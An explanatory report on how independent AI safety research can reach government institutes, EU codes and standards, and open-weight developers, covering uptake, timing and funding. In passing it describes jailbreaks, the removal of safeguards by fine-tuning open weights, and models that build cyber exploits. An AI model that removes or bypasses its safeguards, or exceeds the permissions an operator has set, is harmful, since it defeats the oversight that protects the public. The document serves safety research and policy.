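# Designing Independent AI Safety Research for Governments, Standards Bodies and Open-Weight Developers

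## Who can use outside safety research besides the closed labs

Independent AI safety research is research on the risks of AI systems by people who neither work for the systems' developer nor answer to it. Some are academics, some work at non-profits, and a few work alone. They build tests for dangerous abilities, devise techniques that make models harder to misuse, and find out where existing safeguards fail. A test protects people only if someone runs it, so the value of this research depends heavily on uptake, meaning whether its audience uses it.

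Four audiences besides closed labs can use outside safety research, and some of them can do so without a lab's consent. A closed lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that offers its strongest models only through its own services and keeps their weights private. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Most advice on getting research adopted assumes that the audience is a closed lab, which the researcher must persuade to use the work. The lab may decline, or it may adopt the work and drop it a year later.

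### The four audiences

A government AI institute is a state body that tests advanced AI or funds research on its safety. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and ten other countries now have similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). An institute decides which models to test and how, and which outside work to pay for. In February 2026 AISI announced 60 projects under its Alignment Project, a grant programme for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

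AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on the labs' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The MPs want a new regulator, separate from AISI, with power to demand independent verification of safety claims and to prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A month earlier, the Cabinet Office had undertaken only to explore stronger legal protections, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). More recently, 10 Downing Street said in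 *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion, which would give the institute a role in drafting standards as well as testing models.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an executive order that tells federal bodies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence"; the older abbreviation is still better known. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and evaluations of American and foreign systems. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 told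 agencies to design a scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November would make such reviews compulsory but assign them to the National Security Agency.

CAISI is also a weak institution to rely on. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI now reports informally to a White House office. The story also says that CAISI no longer publishes its research, which is too broad if it means everything the centre writes. In the autumn of 2026, CAISI and two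 security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, which ExecutiveGov summarised in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Congress asked a narrower question in August, about the missing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Losing those reports is more serious for outside researchers, because the reports would show whether CAISI had used their methods.

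The drafters of codes of practice are a different audience. In the EU, a code of practice is a voluntary document that describes how a company can meet a legal duty. The most relevant one here covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. Independent experts wrote this code, which was published on 10 July 2025. They decided what good practice consists of but could not compel anyone to follow it. The legal duties come from the EU's AI Act and bind providers whether or not they sign the code. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

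The safety and security chapter, one of three in the code, applies only to models with systemic risk. The AI Act uses that term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission lists Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories of the whole code, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter alone. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, though the Commission warns that it may not be up to date. Providers that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show this by other means, so the code has much less influence on how they do so.

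Technical standards committees write in more detail, and their work carries a larger legal benefit. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. For the AI Act, these standards are written by JTC 21, a joint committee of two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) compare such standards to officially approved manuals. The Act requires providers to achieve certain safety outcomes using state-of-the-art methods, but it doesn't specify the methods because the legislator expected technical experts to do so. Outside research can therefore help establish which methods are state of the art.

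JTC 21 cannot compel anyone either, and a provider may ignore its standards and interpret the law for itself. But a provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities and courts presume that it meets the legal requirement the standard covers. The European Commission says this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity." No code of practice carries that benefit. The standards now in preparation, however, deal with high-risk AI systems (those for sensitive uses such as recruitment) and cover matters like data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. A team with a new test for whether a frontier model helps people make weapons would find little room for it in these standards, whereas the code's safety chapter is about such models. The Commission may request further standards later. It expected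 the first of the current batch in 2026, and each must pass the Commission's review before it is cited, so a standard can exist for some time without giving anyone the presumption.

The last group is the developers of open-weight models, such as Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of these models. The models are not necessarily open source in the older sense, because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). The developers decide what safety training a model gets, which tests it must pass, and whether to release it at all. After release, they rely on a licence to restrict how people use the model, and the licence is hard to enforce. Meta's licence forbade military use, but its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

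### Three routes that bypass the closed lab

Research can take effect through regulation. If JTC 21 wrote a university group's method for checking training data into a standard, and the Commission cited that standard, companies selling high-risk systems in Europe would have a strong legal reason to use the method, even if they had never heard of the university. The Act binds these companies, and the standard describes one way to comply. The standard would still carry much more weight than a recommendation, because a company that chose another way to comply would have to justify it.

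A public body can also use the research in its own testing or purchasing. NIST reports that CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit, have a research agreement to develop methods for evaluating an AI system when secrecy, privacy or property rights prevent the parties from sharing the model, the data or the test. ExecutiveGov adds that NIST plans to use the results for voluntary standards. CAISI has also agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation during procurement for USAi, a platform through which agencies adopt generative AI. A test that helped decide which models reach such a platform would matter to developers even if no law required them to pass it. However, purchasing rules do not have to depend on tests. One of the bills that MeriTalk describes would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices because of their origin,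 regardless of any safety results.

The remaining route is free release, in which researchers publish a tool that anyone can build into their own work. The closest case on record comes from government rather than independent research. AISI built evaluation tools for its own use, and safety non-profits around the world adopted them, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who give no figures. An independent group could publish on the same terms. Nobody would have to grant permission, but users would not have to tell the researchers that they had adopted the tool.

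For tests in particular, free release conflicts with government use. Scale AI, a commercial firm, partnered with CAISI to build DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale kept the data private. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn widely circulated tests, which makes good scores less meaningful. NIST seems to share this concern, since in July 2026 it launched a programme that evaluates models on data it keeps private. A researcher with a new test may therefore have to choose between publishing it for many users and keeping the questions secret for one government user. Tools for running tests, such as AISI's, do not have this problem.

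### Five levels of uptake

People say that a piece of research "had an impact" when they mean very different things. It helps to separate five levels.

1. Cited: the audience refers to the work in a document of its own.
2. Written into a text: a code, standard, guideline or purchasing document contains the method itself.
3. Required: a law, contract or purchasing rule obliges somebody to apply it.
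4. Practised: developers or testers in fact apply it.
5. Shown to reduce risk: there is evidence that harm, or the chance of harm, fell because they did.

Safety research can be written into a code and still go unused. In a hypothetical case, a university group devises a test of whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) stays within the permissions its operator has set. A government institute cites the test in a report, and the drafters of a code then list it in an appendix as one of four acceptable ways to check an agent's behaviour. The group can truthfully say that its work is in the code, but every provider chooses one of the other three checks because they are cheaper, and no one runs the group's test. Even if the drafters had made the test compulsory, providers might have run it on an agent with most of its tools disconnected, which would meet the requirement as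 written but reveal almost nothing.

A method in a cited harmonised standard falls between the second and third levels, because a provider may use a different method but loses the presumption of conformity if it does. Research does not have to move through the levels in order. Non-profits use AISI's tools although no rule requires them to, and freely released research will often be adopted in the same way.

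Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 frontier models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it answered anyway in most cases. These results are useful evidence about present safeguards, but they won't reduce risk until a developer changes a model in response and someone checks that the change worked.

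### Why publishing the weights changes the problem

A closed lab runs its model on computers it controls. If an outsider reports a flaw, the lab can retrain the model, put a filter in front of it, close the accounts of people who exploit the flaw, or withdraw the model. Many of these measures are part of the service around the model, not the model itself.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and share them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to use a filter with it. Safeguards inside the model are copied with the weights, but Özcan and colleagues note that users can train them away at little cost, and that even well-meaning users may accidentally weaken them when adapting a model for harmless purposes, in ways that standard tests miss. Whether any internal safeguard can withstand such changes is a separate technical question.

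Open weights change what outside researchers can usefully offer and when. A closed lab could switch on a monitoring scheme for all its users, but with an open-weight model the scheme reaches only the operators who choose to install it. If a flaw is found a month after release, the developer can fix it in the next model but not in copies already downloaded. According to Özcan and colleagues, the drafters of the EU code saw this difficulty and encouraged open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model.

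How much this matters depends on the model. Some of the ten text-generating models downloaded most from Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times the size of others, and a small model may pose little danger however freely it circulates. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they refused to count that as evidence of safety. Their case rests on the certain loss of control and an uncertain forecast of what more capable models will allow. The MPs were concerned enough about the loss of control to include the lack of safeguards for irreversible releases among the ten gaps they want Parliament to close.

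Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders access that closed labs restrict. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. An independent group with enough computing power could download either model and test it without asking permission. The lack of legal powers that worries the MPs hardly matters for models like these after release. Before release, when a bad result could still stop publication, an outsider needs the developer's cooperation just as much as with a closed lab.

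## Choosing an audience and a research question

Researchers can start with the danger they want to study, but they should choose the exact research question only once they know whose decision they hope to change, because the four audiences make different decisions and need different evidence. A correct result that would help a developer's training team decide what to do next may be useless to the drafters of a code.

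### Starting from a decision

A research plan should answer five questions before anyone designs an experiment.

1. What decision should the research change?
2. Who makes it? The answer should be a post or a small group, since "the EU" and "Alibaba" are too large to persuade.
3. When do they make it?
4. What evidence may they use? Some people can rely on confidential data, while others need a method that anyone can check.
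5. Which developers does the decision reach?

Suppose a university group can measure how much fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) makes a model stop refusing to help with cyberattacks. The relevant decision at a government institute is which tests to run on the next open-weight model, and the head of the cyber team probably makes it before the model appears. That person can accept secret test questions but has to run the test within days and trust the score. The group should therefore study whether two teams testing the same model get the same result.

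The drafters of the EU code would decide whether to list the measurement as one way providers can check their safeguards. They need a method that every provider can follow from a written description, so secret questions would be a handicap. They would also want to know whether a model with a good score is harder to misuse, which requires a different study with attackers of varying skill.

To decide how to train the next model, a developer's training team needs to know which change in training improves the score and how much that change reduces ordinary performance, so a measurement alone won't help it much. With JTC 21, the group would probably get no further than the first question, since the standards now in preparation leave little room for a test of this kind. An afternoon's reading could show this before the group commits two years of work.

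Before it starts, the group can also write down what the decision-maker would do after a good result and after a bad one. If the answers are the same, the research can't change the decision. A developer that has already announced a release for next week may well release the model whatever the test shows, so the group would do better to aim at the developer's next model.

### How the four audiences compare

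| | Government AI institute | Drafters of the Code | Standards committee | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Weeks to months | Until the next revision | Usually years | Until the next suitable model |
| Binding force | Usually none | Voluntary, but a way to meet legal duties | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity after citation | None beyond the developer's own choice |
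| Developers reached | Those that cooperate, and any that publish weights | Signatories with the most capable models | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU | One, plus those who build on its models |
| Technical capacity | High, with its own tests | Expert, but without a laboratory | Expert, but without a laboratory | High, with the training data to hand |
| How easily undone | A new budget or leader is enough | Takes a revision | Takes a new standard or a withdrawn citation | The next model can omit it |

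Institutes can work quickly. NIST (2026) published a summary of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, a month after the model's release. But CAISI presumably had most of its tests ready, and an unfamiliar outside test would take longer to adopt. Institutes can also run demanding experiments. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

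An institute without legal powers may still get a flaw fixed. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan spoke of working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use. He was praising his own government's work, so his statement is weak evidence of how often this happens.

Open-weight developers release models often, which gives researchers frequent chances to influence them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates Z.ai's GLM-5 to 11 February 2026 and GLM-5.1 to 7 April. GLM-5.2 followed in June and GLM-5.3 by mid-September, so a group that missed one release had another chance within about three months. Changes to the training data can take longer, because the developer must make them before training starts and may not train every new version from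 scratch.

A developer can drop a method from its next model without telling anyone. Many people have to agree to change the Code or the standards, so a new method takes a long time to get in but is also harder to remove.

### A worked example in developer-years

Some of these differences fit into one rough measure. A developer-year is one developer using the method for one year, and the expected number is:

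developer-years = p × n × (T − w)

p is the probability that the audience adopts the method, and n is the number of developers that would then use it. T is the horizon in years, counted from the day the researchers finish, and w is the wait in years before use begins. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Audience | Probability of uptake | Developers reached | Wait | Over three years | Over five years |
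|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | 0.4 | 2 | 6 months | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Code of Practice | 0.12 | 10 | 18 months | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| One open-weight developer | 0.2 | 1 | 3 months | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The institute's three-year figure, for instance, is 0.4 × 2 × 2.5. The institute is narrowly ahead over three years and the Code is ahead over five, because use through the Code starts a year later but then adds 1.2 expected developer-years annually, compared with 0.8 for the institute. The totals meet at three and a half years. On these numbers, a group should choose the institute if it expects the greatest danger within three years, and the Code if its horizon is longer.

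Small changes to the assumptions alter the ranking. If the Code's revision were delayed by a year, its totals would fall to 0.6 and 3.0, and the institute would lead at both horizons. If the chance of getting into the Code were 0.08 instead of 0.12, the Code's total would never reach the institute's. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to distinguish 0.08 from 0.12, so the calculation is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing an audience.

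The formula also assumes that every developer will use a method once the audience adopts it. If the Code listed the method as one option and half of the providers chose a cheaper one, the Code's totals would be 0.9 and 2.1.

Developer-years don't include the copies and derivatives of open models. The open-weight developer is counted as one developer in the table, although thousands of people may run and modify its model. Its true figure could be much higher, since safety improvements reach everyone who uses the model unaltered. But many people alter models to remove the safeguards. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper reported that a search of Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" found some 7,000 models that users had fine-tuned for this purpose.

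The size of the effect is also missing. To match the institute over three years, the method would have to reduce risk nearly four times as much per developer-year at the open-weight developer. That could happen if the developer has few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. A safeguard would change more at Z.ai than at Anthropic, provided that users left it in place.

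People even disagree about whether some measures would help or harm. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, points out that the company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, and argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because attackers change tactics faster than a hospital can. If Delangue is right, research that led developers to withhold models like GLM-5.2 would do harm that developer-years do not measure.

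### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Dangerous abilities have usually appeared first in closed models and some months later in open-weight ones. The length of that lag affects which audience a researcher can reach in time.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged behind the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled test data. This criterion is generous, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher.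 Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and closed labs do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance.

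AISI tested only cyberattack skills and found in July 2026 that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Its internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. It also warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

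A partial answer came within months, from Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. Five months after Anthropic announced that model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. The paper came from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger of open weights. But Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) found a similar lag using a separate index. Epoch researchers then used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases. Each cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

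Other measures give both shorter and longer lags. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*), whereas AISI put it five months behind on its short cyber tasks. The newest estimate is much lower. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out on 4 November, matched a closed model only 64 days older. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Raschka's figures, like Epoch's, leave out closed models that the public could not use.

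Four to seven months is a reasonable planning figure for cyber abilities, but applying it to biology or deception would be rash because AISI did not test those here.

### What the lag means for timing

AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed systems, but for researchers it is a deadline. If a closed model shows a new dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model may have it by the summer, and once that model is released, nobody can add a safeguard to the copies. Under the hypothetical waits above, advice to a developer would arrive after three months, in time for the summer model. Advice to an institute would arrive at about the same time as the model, and a change to the Code would come about a year too late.

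Research for the Code therefore has to address dangers that closed models have not yet shown, or develop methods that stay useful when the danger changes. A good procedure for checking whether fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards would still be useful in three years, unlike a list of the cyberattacks that current models can carry out.

Some work has to be finished sooner than the lag between closed and open-weight models suggests. A group that wants a developer to leave dangerous material out of the training data has to persuade the developer before training begins, which may be months before release. The research also takes time, so a year-long project that starts only when a closed model shows a dangerous capability will miss the first open-weight models that have it. It makes sense to develop a test on existing open models so that it is ready when a more capable one appears.

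Developers sometimes launch a model as a service shortly before publishing its weights, which leaves a short interval in which a test could still affect publication. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A joint preliminary assessment by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) described the weights as still to come and found the model's cyber abilities significantly below those of the newest leading models. An outside test could have contributed only if it had been ready before the launch and had taken less than eleven days to run.

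### Whether to write for officials at all

The main argument for writing for officials is that rules can apply to developers who would never adopt safety measures voluntarily. Özcan and colleagues describe developers' safety efforts as "fundamentally voluntary and company-dependent" and note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A company can also easily withdraw a pledge. The Next Web reported that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer journalists' questions about it. An outside group is unlikely to persuade such a company by sending it a paper.

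This argument is stronger for possible rules than for many existing ones. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly does not yet cover open models, and the Code has less influence on companies that have not signed it.

Rules are also slow, and the European standards have already run late. Casper observed that powerful new open-weight models were arriving every few weeks, and he considers them the most important place to apply safeguards research. A researcher who accepts his view has good reason to work directly on safeguards for these models without waiting for the rules.

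Politics can also undo the work. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks. The worked example assumes that use continues to the horizon. If the institute dropped the method 15 months after adopting it, its total would be 1.0 developer-years at either horizon, instead of 2.0 and 3.6. An executive order can be as fragile as a company's pledge, because one person or one board can cancel either. A method in a cited standard is safer because many more people would have to agree to remove it.

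Outsiders also lack access to the strongest models, so their advice to officials may rest on older ones. This objection is weak for research on open-weight models, which outsiders can download. AISI says that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, requires access to the weights. The objection is serious for claims about closed labs. A group that has tested only open models will be several months behind on capabilities and won't have seen the monitoring and filters that a closed lab runs around its model.

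Finally, writing for officials can lead researchers to favour what is easy to state over what matters. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, and reported in one line that it may be more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST added that users who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards however robust they are. Casper argues that testers should instead try to remove the safeguards by altering the weights, though he concedes that nobody is sure which tests of this kind are best. Their results are harder to summarise because they depend on how much fine-tuning an attacker can do and with what data. A group that wants to be quoted therefore has a reason to test resistance to jailbreaks, even if removal of the safeguards is the greater danger. It can avoid this bias by choosing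 which danger to study before it considers the audience, and letting the audience determine only how it tests and reports that danger.

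## Doing research that government AI institutes will use

A government AI institute can pay for outside research, use it in its own tests, write it jointly with outsiders, or pass its conclusions on to ministers and regulators. It may do several of these with one project. AgentHarm, a 2024 set of 110 tasks, tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful requests. Researchers at Gray Swan AI, a security company, and AISI, the British institute, helped write it, and anyone can run it with AISI's free software.

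The research an institute funds often differs from the research it uses. It may fund a theory that nobody can apply for years, or regularly run a test whose author it never paid. Advice to ministers is the hardest use to trace, because officials publish little of it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, research from one of its funds "could be applied to real world model testing" and could support policy advice, but this wording doesn't commit AISI to either use.

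### Reading an institute's agenda

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* starts from two questions: how to stop an AI system from endangering collective security even when it tries to, and how to design a system that doesn't try. Researchers usually call the first problem control and the second alignment. AISI divides both into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and suggests that readers go straight to their own field. The level of detail varies widely between fields, but AISI warns against reading this as a ranking, since it mostly reflects what its staff and collaborators have worked on. Projects outside the list are also eligible if they address one of the two questions.

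AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, focused more narrowly on security problems such as misuse and cyberattacks. It asked for research that would not happen without the grant, so a group that already had funding for a test needed to explain what the grant would add.

CAISI takes its agenda largely from the White House. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on a commercial grants site, counts 17 tasks for CAISI in the administration's AI Action Plan, beginning with tests for abilities that threaten national security, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. In February 2026 CAISI also began an initiative on the security and identity of AI agents, according to Almeida's *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (2026). CAISI probably won't be interested in research on whether hiring software discriminates, even if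 the research is good.

In the EU, the AI Office has a safety unit and buys much of its technical help by tender. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for six lots worth about €9 million in total. Five covered kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. The sixth was for software the Office could use to test agents. Researchers who haven't won a tender can still reach the Office through the scientific panel of independent experts that the AI Act provides for. The panel can formally alert the Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, so a group with an alarming result could take it to a panel member.

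Singapore's government chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute, which makes academic collaboration easier to arrange than it would be with a ministry. In a 2025 joint exercise in testing agents, Singapore led the half on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led the half on cybersecurity. The exercise covered several languages, so an English-only test from outside researchers would have been of limited use.

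Both countries belong to an international network of institutes, which began work in November 2024. In December 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A test may reach several governments at once through the network, provided that they can all run it and get comparable results.

### Choosing between a grant, a contract and open release

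An institute can fund research through a grant, where the researcher has largely framed the question, or through a contract, where the institute specifies the work it wants. Researchers can also release their work openly without an agreement, but they then have to find funding elsewhere.

A grant suits work that may fail and needs staff for a year or more. According to *Strengthening AI Resilience*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 20 projects on protecting social systems and critical infrastructure received up to £200,000 each. AISI's Challenge Fund offered grants of between £50,000 and £200,000, and its timetable allowed about three months from application to the start of work, not counting the time for signing the agreement. That is fast for a public grant but too slow for testing a model due to be released within a month.

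A contract makes more sense when the institute already knows what it needs, or when the work involves material the institute can't release. Under a contract, a research group gives up most of its freedom to change the question halfway through, so if it thinks the specification measures the wrong thing, it has to say so before it bids.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tried something between the two, offering a bounty for outside tests in 2024. It told applicants to propose a test first. Those who passed this stage would then build it with regular feedback, by a final deadline of 15 March 2025. This saved both sides wasted work, because nobody had to build a complete test before learning whether AISI wanted it.

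### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before. The project's funding was still much less than the £59 million that ARIA, a British research agency, had set aside for its Safeguarded AI programme.

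By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, charities and foreign government bodies such as the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American centre. Some of the money for outside research therefore comes from companies whose models the research may concern. Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, so a developer could influence what gets funded.

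The first application allowed up to 500 words for the problem and approach, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. AISI judged relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver, and a proposal had to pass on all five. Under actionability, applicants had to explain how their findings would reach the people who could apply them and how the work fitted the needs of industry or regulators. This is much easier for a group that has already identified whose decision it wants to change.

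AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who helped improve the proposal over three or four weeks. AISI kept sponsors off the final panel so that they could not argue for projects they had helped to shape.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It rejected about seven in eight at the first stage, based on some 1,200 words and the applicants' records, but funded most of those it shortlisted. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, but this is weak evidence about whether location mattered without the number of applications from each country.

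The programme also funds research well beyond testing. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language. It also tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI, including what happens when designers decide which events a system remembers.

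In the third project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but it's hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein's method follows a known probability distribution, and the project will test at a larger scale whether that makes training easier to predict and steer.

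None of these three projects offers a test that AISI could run soon, so uptake may take years and may depend on a developer changing how it trains its models. Funding them is still a reasonable use of public money, since commercial testers have little reason to fund such work. The grants averaged about £450,000, and AISI recommended that projects last between six months and two years.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), one of the first papers to come out of the programme, acknowledges support from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Alignment midtraining means training a model on texts about how it should behave, after its general training and before its final tuning. The paper appeared in September 2026, within about a year of the application deadline, and is evidence that the grants are producing research. For most of the projects, it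 is too early to judge whether AISI or a developer will use the research.

The programme's future is less certain than its first year suggested. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promised a second round for the summer. By August, AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A group that had held a project for the second round would have lost at least six months.

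### Settling rights, access and security first

Researchers should check the ownership and licence terms before they accept public money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out its terms in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Grantees own whatever they create, but the funders get a free, worldwide licence that they can pass on to others. This is mostly an advantage for a group that wants its test used, because AISI could give the test to another institute without asking. A group that hopes to sell its test should consider these terms more carefully.

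AISI decides on limits to publication case by case, and the funding agreement is usually not negotiable. A university that discovers a restriction after hiring a doctoral student, who needs publications, has no good options. It is therefore best to ask about limits during the weeks with the research sponsor, when the applicant can still change the plan or withdraw.

The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its milestones. A small non-profit with a one-year grant of £300,000 would spend about £25,000 before the first payment, and more if the payment came late. AISI may make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional cases. Doctoral students can't lead a project unless their university employs them. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. People without an institution may apply, and AISI usually pairs them with one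 that can receive the money. Grantees may not spend the grant on lobbying, so a group that also wants to argue for a law needs a separate budget.

Researchers need a separate agreement for access to unreleased models. According to DIGIT, the Alignment Project offers expert advice and computing, including up to £5 million in cloud credits across the programme, but its listed support does not include this access. Government institutes sometimes have it. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 that cover tests before and after release. Under these agreements, developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

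CAISI could thus run an outside group's test on a model that the group will never be allowed to access. But the group may not see the results either. Before handing over a test, it should ask whether it will get back the scores, a list of questions that turned out to be faulty, or only confirmation that somebody ran the test. Even that confirmation is useful, since without it the group can't show that anyone used its work.

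Researchers also need to agree with the institute on how to handle security risks before the first experiment. Suppose a team finds that an open-weight model can write a working attack on hospital software. The team must already know whom to warn, what to leave out of its paper and how long to wait before publishing. If it tries to settle this with the institute after the discovery, an attacker may find the same flaw before they agree.

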